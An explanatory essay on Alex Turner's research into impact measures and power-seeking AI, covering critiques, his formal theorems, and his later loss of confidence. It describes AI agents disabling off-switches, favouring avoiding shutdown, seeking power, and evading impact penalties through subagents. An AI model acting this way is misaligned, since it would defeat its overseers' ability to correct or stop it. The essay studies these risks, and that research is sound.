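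Turner later acknowledged that AUP would probably rule out the most ambitious work of this kind. To secure humanity's future on its own, an agent needs enough power to stop dangerous AI systems elsewhere, and AUP restricts well-meaning agents as well as bad ones. The remaining tasks must be important enough to justify some harm but require little power. Some safety research might qualify, but this is a much smaller role than people usually imagine for advanced AI.

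Turner's five-minute list included similar doubts. He wrote that solving impact measurement probably wouldn't help with value alignment or with embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. He also found it unclear how impact measures would help humanity reach a good and stable future. A measure might work well only for powerful agents, or it might miss impactful actions when the agent was worse than people at predicting the world.

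He also expected competition to push developers to cut corners. A penalty takes computing power and time to implement, and training takes longer if developers start with a cautious setting and relax it slowly. The overhead in SafeLife was moderate, at about a fifth of the training steps.

Even if a penalty barely reduced an AI's usefulness, some developers might not use it. Turner thought impact measures would matter most in a world where people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Everyone with such a system would then have to keep the penalty in place, and the first to set it too low or discard it "ends the game". Almost any safety method that makes AI less useful has this problem, but an impact penalty is unusually easy to discard, since a developer only has to set λ to zero, however good the formula is.

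The last item on the list is an argument from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Turner quotes it at length in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, the copy of the question on his own site. Christiano wanted AI systems to help people through a difficult period by negotiating agreements, improving institutions and managing the effects of other AI systems. He feared that AI would make the world change faster and faster until people had to rely on it to achieve anything and could no longer choose their own direction. He thought this was more likely to happen over months or years than all at once. Both the good outcome and the bad one transform the world, so he asked in what sense the bad one has the higher "objective impact".

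Attainable utility theory counts this loss of control as an impact, because people who can no longer control events are much less able to get what they want. The AUP method would have more trouble detecting the loss. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so if people are about to hand over another decision whatever the agent does next, the handover affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out.

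Christiano did describe a situation in which people would need low impact. Humanity might have the technology to transform the world quickly, decide not to use it, and worry mainly about transforming the world by accident. He thought this was unlikely, but he also thought somebody very pessimistic about other approaches could still see it as the best hope.

### Turner's reply: penalise power

Turner gave his fullest reply in *Reframing Impact*, which he completed in 2020. He starts with the reason for expecting a misdirected AI to cause a catastrophe, by which he means destroying people's ability to get what they want. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An optimal policy is the most effective way to pursue a goal. If the conjecture is right, a designer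 can prevent catastrophe without knowing what people value, by giving the agent no reason to gain power.

Turner supports the conjecture with two claims. The first is that people can still achieve much of what they want as long as they control the future, because human values do not depend on a tiny detail that an accident could ruin forever. The second is that an AI realistically has reason to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to harm people, or one that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war.

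Joe Collman, a reader, noticed that the wording is weaker than the claim Turner needs, which is that an agent with no reason to seek power has no reason to do anything catastrophic. Even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophe, something else could cause one in its absence. Similarly, people teleported to the moon tend to die because they have no oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had some.

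Krakovna doubted this stronger claim. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills almost everyone. The escape gives the AI no additional power, so a penalty on gaining power would not prevent it. The same penalty might discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, even though reading them would make it better at its job. The harm in this example comes from negligence, which Demski had conceded was a failing of mild optimisers.

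The conjecture also concerns a single AI acting on the world. TurnTrout sets aside the risks that arise when many people deploy similar systems, so the conjecture does not answer Christiano's objection or the worry about competitors who drop the penalty.

To turn the idea into a formula, Turner replaced the random auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent might find a way to become much better at its task while its measured ability to achieve some unrelated goal stayed the same. It cannot become better at its task without becoming better at its task, so he hoped that penalising this ability directly would close the loophole. Write V(s) for the most task reward the agent could collect from state s, and Q(s, ∅) for the most it could collect if it first did nothing for one step. The new penalty is

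$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

where s_a is the state after the action, s_∅ is the state after doing nothing, and 𝔼 means the expected value. The top line counts only gains in future ability, so the agent can collect reward now without paying for it. The bottom line is what the agent would lose by idling for a step. In the gridworld with the off-switch, the earlier formula let an agent without a model disable the switch at any λ up to 1. With the new formula, this happened only at a λ of 0.125 or less.

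Krakovna objected that this version could not prevent side effects even in principle, and that one gridworld was far too little evidence. People who care about the green patterns in SafeLife would still mind an agent destroying them, even if it was not seeking power. Turner agreed that the formula was wrong for SafeLife. He had designed it for superintelligent systems, and thought that a system that remained under human control would avoid breaking vases because it would not want to get into trouble. Putting superintelligent systems first is reasonable, but Wei Dai's objection still applies to ordinary uses.

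Shah questioned whether an agent can pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, find better steel or make the staff work longer hours. He was unsure which of these counted as increasing capacity, and he could not see what the instruction would mean for an agent trying to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but put off answering them.

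### Lowering the penalty step by step

Turner still wanted designers to set λ by starting high and lowering it, and he now worked out that this is safe when useful plans become attractive well before catastrophic ones. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0, a useful plan earns 0.3 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan earns the maximum of 1 with an impact of 10. The agent starts on the useful plan when λ falls below 0.3 and doesn't switch to the catastrophic one until λ falls below about 0.08, which leaves the designer plenty of room to stop.

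If the catastrophe has an impact of only 3, it becomes worthwhile at a λ of 0.33, before the useful plan does, so it is the first thing the designer sees the agent do. The method therefore works only if catastrophes take far more power than useful work does. Turner's illustration used a ratio of ten to one. He proved how much margin a given ratio guarantees, but acknowledged that any estimate of the ratio for a real system would be informal. He also warned against assuming that a λ of 1 is a safe starting value, and suggested starting with an allowance of one paperclip's impact, his unit from 2018.

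This is a good, though partial, reply to Shah. It replaces a general suspicion about trade-offs with a condition that people can check for a particular task. It also identifies a safe direction in which to move Demski's slider, though an impatient user could still move it too far.

An impact measure does not help if the agent can make a catastrophic plan look low-impact, and Stuart Armstrong argued that a capable agent could. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* concludes that an agent can evade a penalty based on its own future abilities by restricting its future actions, for instance with the help of a second agent, and that AUP's limit on power is "mainly neutralised". Turner basically agreed with the diagnosis. He took the problem's persistence through all his changes to the formula as evidence that it was harder than the others, but not as strong evidence that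 nobody could fix it.

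## How and why Turner left impact measures

Turner accepted part of the case against impact measures while he was still working on them. In a 2019 comment, written before *Reframing Impact* began, he agreed that a low-impact system couldn't do "really ambitious stuff", at least for now. He didn't think this mattered much, because he was no longer working mainly to produce a usable penalty. He was excited by what the work taught him about how agents affect each other. Alignment researchers call this deconfusion, research that aims to make a muddled idea clear enough to reason about, whether or not anyone builds something with it.

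### The odds he gave in 2020

Turner finished the series in 2020, after about 700 hours of work, and put probabilities on seven of its claims, including these five:

| Claim | Turner's probability |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| Keeping an agent from gaining power prevents catastrophe, if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 85% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
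| Some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide class of real tasks, with agents less capable than people | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists | 25% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives about 60%. So Turner thought it more likely than not that an agent with no wish for power would be safe, but he doubted that one simple formula could describe such an agent. He had some hope, because design changes had fixed earlier flaws in AUP and because there are many ways to measure power.

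One reader questioned whether the idea made sense without the formula. If impact is a change in what an agent expects to achieve, then a perfectly optimal agent in a fully predictable world never has any impact, because nothing surprises it. Turner answered that people would still say the agent gained power if it gained a lot of money, since they judge power by the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could use. The reader replied that telling an AI to "be nice" would also solve alignment if designers could rely on the ordinary meaning of words. After they continued in private, Turner clarified that he had been defending only the idea, and that its correctness was only mild evidence that a formula could restrain a superintelligent system.

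Turner ended the series by saying he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, citing concerns he had listed in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

On 15 April 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released a podcast in which Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, reviewed the field. Turner noticed that both seemed pessimistic about using impact measures in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. In a comment on the podcast, he broadly agreed. He knew of no good account of how impact measures would scale to AGI, or of how to get everyone to keep their systems low-impact. He also couldn't see how they would help much with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal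 its designers trained it on. He still thought the research was useful because it kept producing results he hadn't expected. He said he might change direction after his doctorate, in about two years.

By the spring of 2020, Turner was already defending the study of impact measures rather than their use, so his later verdict was less of a reversal than it sounds.

### How a penalty became a theory of power

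AUP worked in the gridworlds, but Turner didn't know why preserving an agent's ability to achieve random goals should protect anything that people care about. Daniel Filan, who had answered his question in 2019, asked him about this in September 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk research. Turner's intuitions were that a dead agent can't achieve either of two unrelated goals and that a faster agent can probably do better at both. He worked through very small examples to find out what about the world's structure made this so, and realised that the same mathematics would bear on instrumental convergence.

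Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021. For an agent in state s, the definition is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \Big(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\Big) \times \underset{R}{\text{average}}\,\Big(V_R(s) - R(s)\Big)$$

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V_R(s) is the most reward the agent could collect under R starting from s. As before, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The first bracket turns a total over time into an average per step.

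Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

This formula is closely related to the AUP penalty. Power is the average attainable utility over random goals. Apart from scaling, the penalty is the average size of the change an action makes to attainable utility over the auxiliary goals. Increases and decreases don't cancel out, so the penalty is at least as large as the change in the average. If the auxiliary goals are a fair sample, an action that greatly raises or lowers the agent's power will therefore get a large penalty.

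The paper's theorems concern what is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or carry on to one of two other final states, and the three final states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. Carrying on is optimal in four of the six possible orders, because shutdown is worth the most in only two.

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other endings produces a reward function that favours carrying on. If the endings on one path include a copy of those on the other, this swap shows that at least half of the rearrangements of the rewards that favour either path favour the one with more endings. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach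 thousands of endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though they don't resemble the game's score.

The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. The results on shutdown also assume that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Filan pointed out that if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same blank screen, such an agent would have no general preference for staying alive, and Turner agreed. "Most" in the theorems is a count over rearrangements of a reward function, not over the reward functions that designers are likely to write.

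Gaining more power isn't always worth the time it takes. Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. They could spend time upgrading the ability to include that last place, but for nearly every destination it is better to teleport there right away. He told Filan that the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change people's views of the risk from real AI systems.

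In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They showed that an agent can still tend to seek power if its decision-making is retargetable, roughly meaning that changing the agent's goal can redirect it to many different outcomes.

### What he doubted by 2021

In the AXRP interview, Turner separated two hopes for impact measures. The first was the practical hope that they would stop a robot from breaking things while it does its job. He still wanted to see AUP tried in a simulated three-dimensional world. The second was that they would restrain an AGI whose designers had given it the wrong goal, and he had become less excited about that.

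He gave three reasons. Even if developers could control an AI's impact perfectly, competing firms would each allow a little more, and somebody would eventually allow too much. Impact measures also didn't address inner alignment. Finally, he had designed AUP for agents that maximise an objective, but he had come to think that maximising was the wrong way to get the kind of system people want. His work on power, which tried to explain why AUP worked, suggested that very few objectives are safe to maximise, and human goals didn't seem well described as maximising an objective anyway.

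Filan also raised a technical problem from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The stepwise baseline compares shutting the door with doing nothing at that point, which would let the vase break. Saving the vase therefore counts as impact, so the agent leaves the door open. Turner had no clean solution. He said he didn't yet understand what makes doing nothing a good standard of comparison, or how to choose a standard in a world where an agent has no way to do nothing. But he didn't include this among his reasons for losing interest in the larger hope.

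### "Pointless"

Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and published a long account of it, starting with his mistakes. He wrote that AUP was "pointless for AGI alignment", but in the same sentence he marvelled that an agent had become cautious in a complicated game just by preserving its ability to pursue one learned goal. He thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

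Turner's explanation for leaving was mostly about his own motives. In the summer of 2019, Filan advised him to put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself he should read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation. He had stayed with familiar problems with clear boundaries because he enjoyed proving new theorems, whether or not they mattered for alignment.

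Turner had found something else to work on a few months earlier, in a conversation with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. Pope had started by asking how people come to have their values, and the two developed his answer into shard theory. According to this theory, people and trained networks have many smaller goals that are activated in different situations, rather than one fixed objective.

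This made Turner more hopeful about alignment and less hopeful about AUP and other older proposals. He found it odd to be less hopeful about the older proposals, because his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for them and could admit it only once he had another reason to be hopeful.

Turner therefore used "pointless" to report a loss of confidence, not to conclude an argument against AUP. He openly admitted that he couldn't cite a refutation.

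Another researcher who had given up on impact measures agreed that they weren't very useful for alignment, apart from deconfusion, but asked why Turner also regretted the work on power-seeking. Turner asked the researcher to imagine someone writing that alignment might never have been solved without that work, which didn't sound to him like something that would really happen. The researcher thought it might, and had often found the paper useful for explaining the danger to people in machine learning, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay.

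### If reward is not the goal

By October 2024 Turner thought the power-seeking papers were wrong to treat reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

In his view, reward is a signal that the training process uses to adjust a network. It strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action, but the trained system need not want reward or even think about it. He added a warning about this to the *Reframing Impact* post that introduces the penalty on an agent's ability to do its own task. He wrote that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, while in fact reward "chisels circuits into the AI".

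The warning doesn't explain what this means for AUP, but some consequences seem to follow. Subtracting a penalty from reward would only make training less likely to reinforce high-impact actions in the situations that come up during training. It wouldn't give the system a motive to avoid impact. The system's caution in a new situation, such as its first real chance to take control of something important, would depend on how the network generalises, and no choice of λ could guarantee it. Turner's procedure for lowering λ step by step would lose much of its support, because it assumes an agent that maximises the penalised reward. The SafeLife results would be largely unaffected, because they are measurements of what trained networks did.

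### A robot that knows about the vase

Turner's other reason from October 2024 was that AI had developed differently than he had imagined. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected a longer path to AGI, through robotics and through agents competing in simulated games. Instead, AI learned from language and picked up human concepts on the way. The old worry about a robot that smashes vases to clean the floor faster now seemed "quaint" to him. A robot running on a language model would know that someone who asks for a clean room doesn't want a broken vase. It might still break one by accident if it was bad at predicting the effects of its movements.

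He thought AUP might still help train agents built on language models to check with people before doing anything with a large impact. He added that simply asking the agent to check in might be enough.

He had considered something similar in 2018. The agent would compare an action with pressing a button that asks its engineers to inspect the plan and then waiting for a month or two, rather than with doing nothing. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, leaving it with very little power. Going ahead without asking would then count as a large gain in power. By 2021 he had not thought about such schemes for some time, mostly because he had become more pessimistic about restraining an AGI in this way.

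### Which reasons the critics had given

Some of Turner's later reasons resemble points from the 2019 discussion, and others are new.

| Turner's later reason | When he gave it | Nearest point in April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact systems can't do very ambitious work | 2019 | Shah's conflict between safety and usefulness |
| Developers would loosen or drop the penalty | 2020 and 2021 | Turner's own list, and Demski's slider |
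| Impact measures don't help much with inner alignment | 2020 and 2021 | Turner's doubt that they would help with value alignment or embedded agency |
| Maximising an objective is the wrong approach | 2021 | Demski's preference for mild optimisation |
| Reward is not the agent's goal | By 2024 | None |
| Language models understand what people leave unsaid | 2024 | None |

The resemblances don't show that the critics persuaded Turner. The closest match is the worry about competition, which was on the list he wrote before anyone answered. He thanked Shah, Demski and Krakovna for feedback on *Reframing Impact*, but he didn't credit any of the seven answers with changing his mind. The match with Demski is also loose, because Demski wanted an agent that optimises less hard, whereas Turner had come to doubt that people should think of a good agent as maximising an objective at all.

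Four of the seven had begun with doubts about measurement, but Turner's later reasons don't include them. Filan raised one of these doubts again in 2021, when he asked how AUP would handle an atmosphere full of separate particles. Turner still disagreed with him, replying that designers could write the auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward and that this should generally work.

Turner also never adopted Wei Dai's objection that AUP would still allow harms short of catastrophe. He remained more hopeful about preventing ordinary side effects than about restraining an AGI.

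### Knowing about a harm and avoiding it

Turner argues that a language model knows what people would mind and that it acts accordingly. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model could recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway. This failure would differ from the one in the old examples, where a robot breaks a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases.

People would want some restraint on a model like that which doesn't depend on the model acting on what it has learned. A penalty on gaining power might help when the harmful action also increases what the agent can do. But Turner had tested AUP only in gridworlds and SafeLife, and it would be far harder to estimate what an agent could achieve with access to the whole internet.

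### Where AUP has returned

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi uses AUP's idea of penalising changes in attainable utility for one of the four safety terms that rank above the task. He adapts it to agents that can't see the whole state of the world, so they calculate their attainable utilities from their beliefs about what state they are in.

Turner had hoped that a single penalty would protect the vase and also stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Nayebi uses AUP only to keep impact low. Separate terms, all ranked above AUP, cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch available and telling the truth.
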